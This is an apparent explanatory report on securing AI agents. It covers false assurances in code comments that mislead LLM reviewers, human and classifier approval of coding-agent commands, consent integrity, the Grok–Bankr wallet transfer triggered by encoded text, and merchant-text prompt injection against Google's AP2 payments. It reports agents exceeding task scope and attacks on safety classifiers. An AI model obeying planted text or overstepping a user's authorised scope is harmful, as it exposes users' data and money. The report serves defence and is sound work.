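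Thornton advises against stripping comments because they can help a model understand the code, but his evidence is thin. With comments removed, a DeepSeek model's catch rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0%, and Perplexity's model lost 1 point. But Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 94.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-5.2's from 91.9% to 95.9%. The DeepSeek model had also scored 89.0% on the original programs without comments, and by Thornton's own test, that difference was compatible with chance.

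The second model can review the code twice, once with comments and once without, and keep every finding from either pass. In Thornton's test this caught 96.1% of the flaws. It doubles the number of reviews and can increase but not reduce false alarms, which he did not measure.

His best result, 96.9%, came from giving the model a scanner's alerts to verify. That may be too optimistic for real projects, because he had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the test, whereas scanners often miss the flaws in generated code. Liu and Gao also found that true notes barely helped.

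The description is still useful after the security review, when a reviewer can compare it with what the code does. Sashiko has a separate stage for this, which looks for missing pieces and undocumented side effects. If the shop's pull request was described as "Add order lookup by surname" but also changed who could issue refunds, this comparison could reveal the mismatch.

Having the model judge the code before it sees the notes may not be enough. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat judge each function without notes, then reconsider its verdict with them. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised detection by only about 5 points over showing the notes from the start. The model could still drop a correct finding once it read the assurance. A safer design would save the first pass's findings and let the later pass add to them but not delete them. Neither Liu and Gao nor Thornton tested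 that rule, and it would also preserve the first pass's false alarms.

### Checking claims one by one

Adding a warning to the prompt takes less work, but early gains can shrink on new code. Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, and deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on 83 functions. They had picked this wording as the best of four on those same functions. On 66 new functions, the gain was 8 points and no longer significant. Shahriar and colleagues also found that standard defences in the prompt, such as telling a model to ignore everything except the code, failed to protect its verdicts.

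A general warning still leaves the model to decide which claims to check, which is the step where it originally failed. A model told to be careful can still treat a specific, plausible assurance as already checked. Printing the source line beside each note did not help either, even though the line contradicted the false claim. The model compared the two only when the task required it.

Thornton's results are somewhat more favorable to warnings. When he told the commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted, the number of new misses fell from 14 to 4. But the comments had little overall effect even without the warning, so this is weak evidence that a warning would stop an attack that works.

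Liu and Gao had more success when they made checking a separate task. In its own call, the model receives the code and a numbered list of claims. For each claim, it must quote the line that decides the answer and reply "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear". The reviewing model then receives the confirmed claims, the unclear claims, labeled as such, and a separate list of the refuted claims.

| Change to the review | Effect on detection under false assurances |
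|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, not significant |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 points at first; +8 on new functions, not significant |
| Judge the code first, then read the notes | About +5 points |
| Check claims separately and hide the refuted ones | About +6 points |
| Check claims separately and show the refuted ones | +12 points for deepseek-chat; +6 for qwen-plus, not significant |

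The last row comes from the final test on 300 new pairs, for which Liu and Gao fixed the method in advance. Deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by about 5 points with true notes, but either change could be due to chance.

The 12-point gain is larger than the 6 points deepseek-chat had lost to false assurances on the same functions. The refuted claims may therefore have helped the model find the flaw, because a false claim that a check exists shows where the check is missing. That would also explain why hiding the refuted claims helped less. The model still missed about a third of the vulnerable functions.

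Separate checks work only for claims that can be checked against the available code. A description might say that the security team has approved a change, or that another service cleans the input before it arrives. Neither claim can be verified from the function alone, so the right answer is "unclear". The review software should then pass the claim to a person who can look up the approval or inspect the other service, and should not count it in the change's favour until that person confirms it.

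## What does a person check when an agent asks for permission?

Most people check very little before approving an agent's request, and the request often leaves out information they need. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts for single actions. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid participants stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. More informative prompts help, but software that requests approval for every command it can't explain will do so for nearly every command. Sandboxes and fixed prohibitions limit the damage without relying on human attention, so people can focus on a few high-stakes actions.

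### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse an agent's action before it runs. For a coding agent, the prompt usually shows a command, sometimes with a short description.

The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build files and build a program again. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes. A person would see the same prompt in a project where the command removes only the build files and in one where it also removes the source code and its history.

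Whether a request is safe can also depend on the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request suggests a problem.

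To refuse for a good reason, a person needs to know exactly what will run, what it will change or send, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it fits the original request. An ordinary prompt shows at most the first of these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files.

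*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Most said they looked harder at unexpected requests and at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the point of working faster.

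### How often people stop a dangerous action

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that people read plans but approve prompts without reading them, though neither figure measures how well they spot danger. A perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, and someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

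Anthropic's experiment directly tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands.

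Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved. Of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, people blocked only six, or 5%. A tester who checked everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. People mostly caught commands that auto mode also caught, so they added less as a second check than expected from their overall rate.

The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, some of the drop could come from differences between people, since those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

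The study has other limits that make its exact rates uncertain. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester received only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands. The company published the results while making auto mode its default, so it had a product decision to defend. Still, these limits are unlikely to reverse a result of 800 against six for commands this obviously dangerous.

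People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions.

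| Experiment and prompt | People | Share of requests that were harmful or unauthorised | Share of those that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, a plain-language prompt for every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompts that state the consequences | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

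The share of bad requests probably explains much of the gap. Repeatedly seeing bad requests gives people a reason to keep checking, which they lack after approving 50 harmless commands. Attacks are rare in ordinary work, so Anthropic's experiment is closer to real conditions in this respect. The experiments also used different actions. Most of Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider dangerous.

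Hossain and colleagues also tested prompts with more information. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action and 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% with a fourth version, which combined the same facts as the log into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

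The last improvement is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the statement did no better than the log. With the fuller prompts, people also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour.

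### What the automatic check misses

By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For many users, the classifier now makes most of the decisions they used to make themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions. Leaving these out resembles withholding the author's text from an AI reviewer. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

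The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history.

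Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier by attacking it. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had studied some of them while making the improvements. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The attacks were synthetic and designed to find failures, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. In the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, no planted instructions succeeded against auto mode, but Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of that result.

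An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found many more misses. Its tasks made the user's goal clear but not the permitted scope. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the risky actions. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the risky ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so it was no more likely to block a risky action than a safe one. These tasks were much more ambiguous than normal traffic, and the test took place before the summer's improvements. Still, agents get vague instructions in real work too, and a check on scope would be most useful in those cases.

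More than a third of the actions in that test never reached the classifier, since they were edits to files inside the project. Anthropic allows such edits automatically because developers can review them later through version control. Writing the online shop's vulnerable function would be one of these edits, so scanners, tests and code review would have to catch it.

### Consent integrity

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action, because the agent often writes the description in the approval prompt, and an attacker who influences the agent may be able to make that description differ from what the agent will do.

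*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a remedy called consent integrity, meaning that the action a person approves is the action that runs. The idea comes from digital signatures. A signature is worth little if the document on the screen differs from the data being signed, so designers require that "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets, small devices for approving cryptocurrency payments, do this by sending the payment details from a secure chip straight to a trusted display. Some banks protect their payment confirmation screens similarly.

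For agents, Weng puts a trusted program called a mediator between the agent and the computer. Consent integrity then has four conditions:

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator works out the description from the action itself and does not rely on the agent's account.
2. Faithfulness: the description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords or runs downloaded code, and whether it deletes anything permanently.
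3. Trusted path: the person reads and answers the prompt through a channel that the agent can't alter, cover up or answer.
4. Bind-to-execution: the approval applies only to that exact action.

In Weng's design, the person who approves an action sees the mediator's description of it, and no other action may run under that approval. The prototype enforces this restriction by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved action with that of the action about to run.

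The second condition is harder to meet for agents than for payments. A payment has a recipient and an amount, which a device can show almost directly. An agent's action may be a low-level command that runs a program, and no software can work out in advance what every program will do. Weng therefore weakens the condition so that the mediator has to report every danger its analyser can establish and add an "uninspectable" mark to anything it can't classify. The person may get an unhelpful prompt, but the mediator should never present an action as safe because it couldn't classify it. The remaining failure is a silent pass, in which a harmful action runs with neither a warning nor an uninspectable mark.

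Weng built a prototype of the analyser, the display and the fingerprint check in about 500 lines of Python. It assumes, but does not enforce, that every action goes through the mediator and that the agent can't interfere with the prompt. Weng then tested the analyser on two public collections of commands, one of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs and one of normal command-line use.

| Analyser's result | 1,330 tool abuses | 28,798 normal commands |
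|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | About 9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The analyser allowed 10.0% of the abuses without prompting for approval, and it prompted more often on normal commands than on abuses. A named danger appeared over three times as often for abuses as for normal commands, so it is informative. The uninspectable mark appeared more often on normal commands, so a person would learn very little from it.

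These rates probably overstate the number of prompts in daily work. The normal commands covered 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, and each example counted once, whereas a developer's agent tends to run the same few tools repeatedly. A team could add those tools to the analyser's trust list, but all the silent passes went through tools already on that list.

### Why fewer silent passes mean more prompts

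The trust list contains tools that may run without a prompt when the analyser finds no specific danger. For any given analyser, a shorter list means that fewer harmful uses pass silently, but more prompts appear. Suppose an agent uses a listed tool 1,000 times and one use is harmful in a way that the analyser misses. That use passes silently. If the team removes the tool from the list, the harmful use triggers a prompt, but so do up to 999 harmless ones. Another option is to improve the analyser, as Weng did with a new check for risky file writes and some related changes, which cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%.

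A prompt also has to lead to a refusal before it prevents harm:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that trigger a prompt × share of those prompts that people refuse.

If people refused the prototype's prompts as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, they would stop about 12% of harmful actions (90% × 13.6%). Emptying the trust list would raise the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt from 90% to 100%. But if the extra prompts lowered the refusal rate from 13.6% to below 12.2%, people would stop fewer harmful actions than before. The refusal rate fell much further than that during Anthropic's sessions.

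This calculation combines two unrelated experiments, and a prompt that describes a danger should work better than one that shows only the command. Weng did not test whether people understand the prompts. The results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that stating the consequences clearly helps, but the mediator can do this only when its analyser can determine them.

Observing what a command does can improve the trade-off. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container with the network switched off. It records changed files and attempted connections, then gives a short report to a language model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In their tests on 102 tasks that hid harmful behaviour inside a project's own tools, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of tasks and blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless commands. When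 the same model had to predict the effects instead of reading a report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. The tests did not include an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to avoid it, for instance by delaying the harm until after approval.

### Choosing a design

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. They found that users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviews that they could neither inspect nor adjust.

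Many users reduce the number of prompts they get, often with rules that are too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Careful rules may not help much either. Yan had 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked about 40% of the unauthorised actions, compared with about 60% for people who received a prompt every time. Some of the rule-setters joined after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

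Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one that the person is more likely to think about. The 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but Anthropic has not reported how many dangerous plans people catch. An agent can also read planted text after approval, then do something that wasn't in the plan. Plan approval therefore needs a later check that compares each consequential action with the plan.

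A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach and lets it work within those limits without asking, so people have fewer decisions to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to its automatic reviewer, advises users who get too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more. However, Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak anything it can read, and an agent with write access to the project can still change the project's code.

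A fixed prohibition works even when the user is tired. OpenAI lets its own coding agents reach expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval only for unfamiliar domains. Claude Code has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A network block is stronger because a hard deny depends on the classifier recognising the action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of developers said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights. A team could turn limits like these into prohibitions. Prohibitions are less useful for actions such as deleting a folder, which may be routine or disastrous depending on the situation.

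Automatic checks can handle many of the actions in between, while a person reviews those that could do serious damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

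Hossain and colleagues suggest also sending people the cases that an automatic monitor can't decide. This would be practical with their monitor, which was undecided in only 8 of 240 test cases, but not with Weng's prototype, which marked most normal commands as uninspectable. A team should measure how often a monitor is undecided on the team's own work before promising that a person will review every undecided case.

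Showing fewer prompts won't be enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining prompts need to show the user's original instruction, the exact target and the expected effects, and the reviewer needs time to check them against something the agent did not write. Before approving the deletion of a customer database, for instance, the reviewer could confirm its name in the hosting company's console, check that a recent backup restores, and ask the person who supposedly requested the deletion whether they did.

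## How can a payment be properly signed and still be wrong?

On 4 May 2026, a trading bot called Bankr sent a stranger 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet tied to xAI's chatbot, Grok. DRB is a minor cryptocurrency, and the tokens were worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Grok had posted a public reply that read like a payment order, and Bankr carried it out. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the wallet's encryption.

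A digital signature proves who authorised a payment and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it can't prove that the payer wanted it. An attacker who influences an agent before the payment is signed can therefore get a payment that passes every cryptographic check. In tests of Google's payment protocol for shopping agents, text written by a merchant got agents to look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of attempts, to alter the cart in 56% and to pick a more expensive product in 73.3%. Fairly simple software can block the lookups and the altered carts. When an agent has been steered towards a product, the records contain no error, so the user has to judge the choice.

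### The Grok and Bankr transfer

Bankr lets people move cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences, including in posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Grok's account had a wallet that nobody at xAI administered.

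The attacker first gave this wallet a membership token that reportedly unlocked wider transfer powers. The attacker then sent Grok an encoded text in a post on X, and Grok published the decoded text in a reply that tagged Bankr's bot. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed this from other posts and the public transaction record because the attacker's own post had disappeared. Since Grok is supposed to answer strangers' questions and Bankr to execute its users' orders, the mistake was to let anything Grok wrote for a stranger count as an order from the wallet's owner.

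Estimates of the loss run from $150,000 in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* to about $200,000 in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds came back. AMBCrypto put the share at 80% to 88% but noted that official statements had not fully confirmed it. Some reports described the rest as an informal reward for finding a bug. A group of DRB holders called it theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after they had obtained his personal details.

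No spending limit, list of approved recipients or human confirmation stopped the transfer. Bankr's documentation described recipient lists and a read-only mode, but these controls were optional and nobody administered the wallet. An earlier version of the bot had also ignored replies from Grok, so that one model's output could not serve as a command to another. The developers lost that block when they rewrote the bot. A routine test after the rewrite, with a harmless order from Grok's account, would probably have revealed that it was missing. The developers have since restored a stronger version of the block and let account owners turn off actions triggered by replies on X.

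### How Google's payment protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, is now developing it further, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Under AP2, the companies handling a purchase need mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised the agent to buy or pay. A chatbot's message alone is not enough to move money.

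AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the goods and signs the checkout, which lists the final items and prices.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one for a particular purchase.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the money.
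- The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves the mandates.

A language model may run any of these except the trusted surface, which must be conventional software. One company can fill several roles.

Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user has authorised these items, and the payment mandate shows the credential provider and the processor that the user has authorised paying for them. Both contain the same cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes an item or a price, the fingerprint no longer matches, so nobody can use a mandate for a $60 pair of shoes to pay for a $600 phone.

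When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The user asks for, say, running shoes, and the agent searches the listings and fills a cart.
2. The merchant signs the checkout.
3. The agent asks the credential provider for the user's payment methods and selects one.
4. The agent drafts both mandates, and the trusted surface displays them.
5. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint scan, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
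6. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the cart, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout before taking the money.

The user can also leave the agent to buy something later, for example when a pair of shoes drops below $100. The user approves "open" mandates that set the conditions and name the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it fills in "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the open ones. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either can refuse and ask for the user to return to approve the final purchase. A dishonest merchant has no reason to do that, so the credential provider's check matters more.

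AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists conditions for a payment: an allowed range for the amount, a total budget for repeated payments, approved payees, approved payment methods and a range of dates.

### What the signatures prove

When all the signatures are valid, they show that the merchant offered this cart at this price, that the user or the user's appointed agent approved it, and that the payment is for that cart. This is valuable evidence in a dispute.

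Limiting that evidence to one purchase required extra checks. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who reused a valid mandate or redirected it to another merchant. Checking only the signature and expiry date stopped none of these attacks. Adding a single-use number and tying the mandate to its merchant and task stopped all of them, with a delay of about 4 milliseconds. Google added defences against reuse in version 0.2.

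The signatures don't show whether the product description was true, why the agent chose that product or whether the mandate's limits match what the user asked for. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. That is a sensible starting point, but the shopping agent drafts the limits, so an attacker who influences it early enough can loosen them before anyone signs.

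### A $50 purchase with an $80 mandate

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A user who will be away during the purchase asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need a spending limit of up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies the tool's output into the open payment mandate, which now allows up to $80 and has no payee list.

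A second agent is supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request, but a software update has loosened its instructions, and it accepts the merchant's explanation. The trusted surface presents the $80 ceiling and the missing payee restriction as an allowance for checkout. No warning has been raised, so the user approves and leaves.

The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera. AP2 counts money in cents, so the credential provider checks whether

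5,000 ≤ 8,000 ≤ 8,000.

The signatures are valid and the amount is within the mandate's range, so the payment goes through. However, the user's actual limit, 5,000 cents, appears only as the minimum of that range. The mandate also has no list of allowed payees, so the credential provider has no basis for rejecting the payee.

Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, applied outside any model, that allows merchant text to be used to report a price but never to raise a ceiling. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, flag a missing payee list and refuse any maximum above the user's limit. The user should enter that $50 limit directly on the trusted surface, because an attacker may also be able to change a limit supplied by the agent. Consent integrity, which ensures that the approved action is the one that runs, would not be enough here because the user did approve $80.

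The example shows what the protocol permits, though not how often it would happen. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment existed. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment.

### Attacks through product descriptions

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports what seem to be the first published prompt injection attacks on AP2, which had not yet reached version 0.2. The shopping agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked for outdoor basketball shoes. Instructions hidden in one product's description put that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the result clearly contradicted the user's preferences. In two of another ten trials, a malicious user got the system to reveal someone else's data.

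Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, later ran a much larger study. They assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant, and tested the sample software that Google publishes with version 0.2. All the customers and cards were fictional. The merchant's text had one of three aims:

- **Exposing credentials:** The text told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This worked in 90% of 50 attempts. The wallet returned a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which is private information but not enough to charge the card. Google has accepted the problem as a bug of moderate severity.
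- **Altering the cart:** The text told the agent to add an item, change a price or redirect the payment, for example. This worked in 56% of 50 attempts, and the altered carts still had valid signatures.
- **Steering the choice:** The text made a false claim about a product, for example that the cheaper of two items had been discontinued and the dearer one had replaced it. The agent recommended the dearer item in 73.3% of 90 attempts.

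Louck and colleagues measured the first two rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in Google's sample agents, and the 73.3% rate on its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Steering worked only 23.3% of the time on the older model, so upgrading made this attack about three times as successful.

The attacks' success also depended heavily on their wording. As Louck and colleagues revised it over three rounds against the same model, credential exposure rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and cart alteration from 14% to 34% to 56%. The final figures therefore apply to a merchant who can test and revise a description, which a real merchant could do by running the public sample software.

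### Why a false fact is harder to resist

Model developers train models to distrust commands that appear inside documents and web pages. A product description should not contain a command to look up someone's card, so a model can reject the command without knowing anything about the product. But shopping agents are supposed to use information such as a notice that an item has been discontinued. A false notice can look exactly like a true one, and the model can only tell them apart by checking the claim against another source.

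Louck and colleagues compared the two approaches, giving an instruction and stating a false fact, by using each to promote a product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) but acted on the false fact in 9 of 32 (28%). The scenarios differed, so the comparison is only rough. Across 27 models from six organisations, the false fact worked 71.8% of the time.

More capable models were not consistently better at resisting it:

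| Model | How often a false claim steered it to the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Seventeen Google models all fell between 23.3% and 73.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the clear exception. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. This suggests that developers can train a model to verify a merchant's claims. But an agent that doubted every stock notice would be annoying to use, so a full comparison would also count how often each model rejected true notices.

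How text reaches the model can matter as much as what it says. Louck and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials. When it fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the more expensive item in all 12. It never did so after fetching a matching page without the claim. Product information normally comes from web pages, so a test that only pastes text into a chat could make an agent look much safer than it is.

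### Which defence stops which attack

The simplest way to protect credentials is to stop the agent from choosing the customer. In the sample software, the agent gives the wallet an email address and gets back that person's payment methods, so planted text can supply a different address. Louck and colleagues replaced the address with a token tied to the logged-in session, so the agent can't look up another customer. Each token works only once, for one cart and one merchant. A wallet could also prevent the leak with an ordinary permission check that refuses lookups for anyone except the logged-in user, but that alone wouldn't stop an attacker from reusing a stolen token.

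To stop altered carts, the software saves a copy of the listing when the agent displays it. Before payment, it checks that every item appears in that copy at the same price, that the quantity matches the request and that the total adds up. It also checks that the payment goes to the merchant who displayed the product. These checks caught all seven types of cart alteration in the study. They use only arithmetic and exact comparisons, so clever wording can't get around them. The checks allow taxes and delivery charges as separate lines if the user saw or authorised them.

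AP2's own limits can also block some altered purchases. Louck and colleagues applied them to altered purchases from 27 models. A payee list blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling set at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling blocked none of the 597 unrequested extras, because the total had not changed. The sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits, so the main check is the user's reading of the final cart.

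| Defence | Exposed credentials | Altered cart | Steered choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the wallet lookup to the logged-in user | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Compare the cart with the saved listing | No effect | Stops added items and changed prices | Lets it through |
| Approved payee list | No effect | Stops payments to unlisted payees | Lets it through if the merchant is listed |
| Spending limit or budget | No effect | Stops totals above the limit | Stops only choices above the limit |
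| Confirmation screen not written by a model | Appears too late | Shows the altered cart to the user | Shows the chosen product to the user |

A steered cart passes the comparison with the listing because the merchant displayed the more expensive product, the agent chose it and the price matches. The checks therefore rejected none of the 68 steered carts. To reject one, the software would need evidence that the merchant's claim was false or that the user would have preferred the other product, and the mandates contain no evidence of either.

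The remaining option is to show the user what happened. Louck and colleagues' rule asks for confirmation whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. It flagged all 68 steered carts, as expected, since every attack promoted a more expensive product. The rule would miss a false claim that promoted the cheapest product, for example, one of poor quality. It also interrupts people who want the better version. In a test of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it asked for confirmation in all 16 cases without a stated budget and in none of the eight with one.

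Using budgets to avoid needless prompts seems to give up some protection, though Louck and colleagues think it doesn't. Suppose a customer with a $150 budget asks for running shoes, and a false stock notice leads the agent to switch from an $80 pair to a $140 pair. The purchase is within budget, so the customer gets no warning and pays $60 more than necessary, although the budget does cap the loss. A safer version would still show the customer the cheaper pair when the price difference is large, though this would add some prompts.

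The confirmation screen should also show both pairs with their prices, and label the claim that the cheaper one is unavailable as coming from the merchant, so that the customer could check another shop. Even if no model writes the screen, a customer who sees only the $140 pair has no reason to object. Louck and colleagues counted how often the warning appeared but did not test whether people act on it. The approval experiments in the previous section suggest that many would click through it, especially if it appeared often.

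### Company payments

Businesses faced forged invoices and false payment requests long before shopping agents existed, and their usual controls still work when an agent prepares the payment. Suppose the online shop has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and drafts payments. An attacker sends an invoice in the name of the shop's packaging supplier, with a new bank account and text that leads the agent to report the change as verified. If an employee approves the payment, the bank receives a genuine instruction from an authorised person.

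Matching the invoice to the order and delivery records catches invented purchases and inflated amounts. The shop ordered 200 boxes at $2 each and its warehouse recorded 200 boxes arriving, so the invoice should be for $400. Ordinary software can make this comparison and hold any invoice that doesn't match. The order and delivery records need to come from the shop's own systems, because an agent that can edit them could make a false invoice match. Matching won't catch a copy of a real invoice on which the attacker has changed only the bank account.

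An employee can catch that by calling the supplier before paying a new account, using a number that the shop had on file before the request arrived. A number from the invoice or the agent may lead to the attacker. The agent should also be unable to change supplier records, because planted text could otherwise get it to replace the trusted number before the call.

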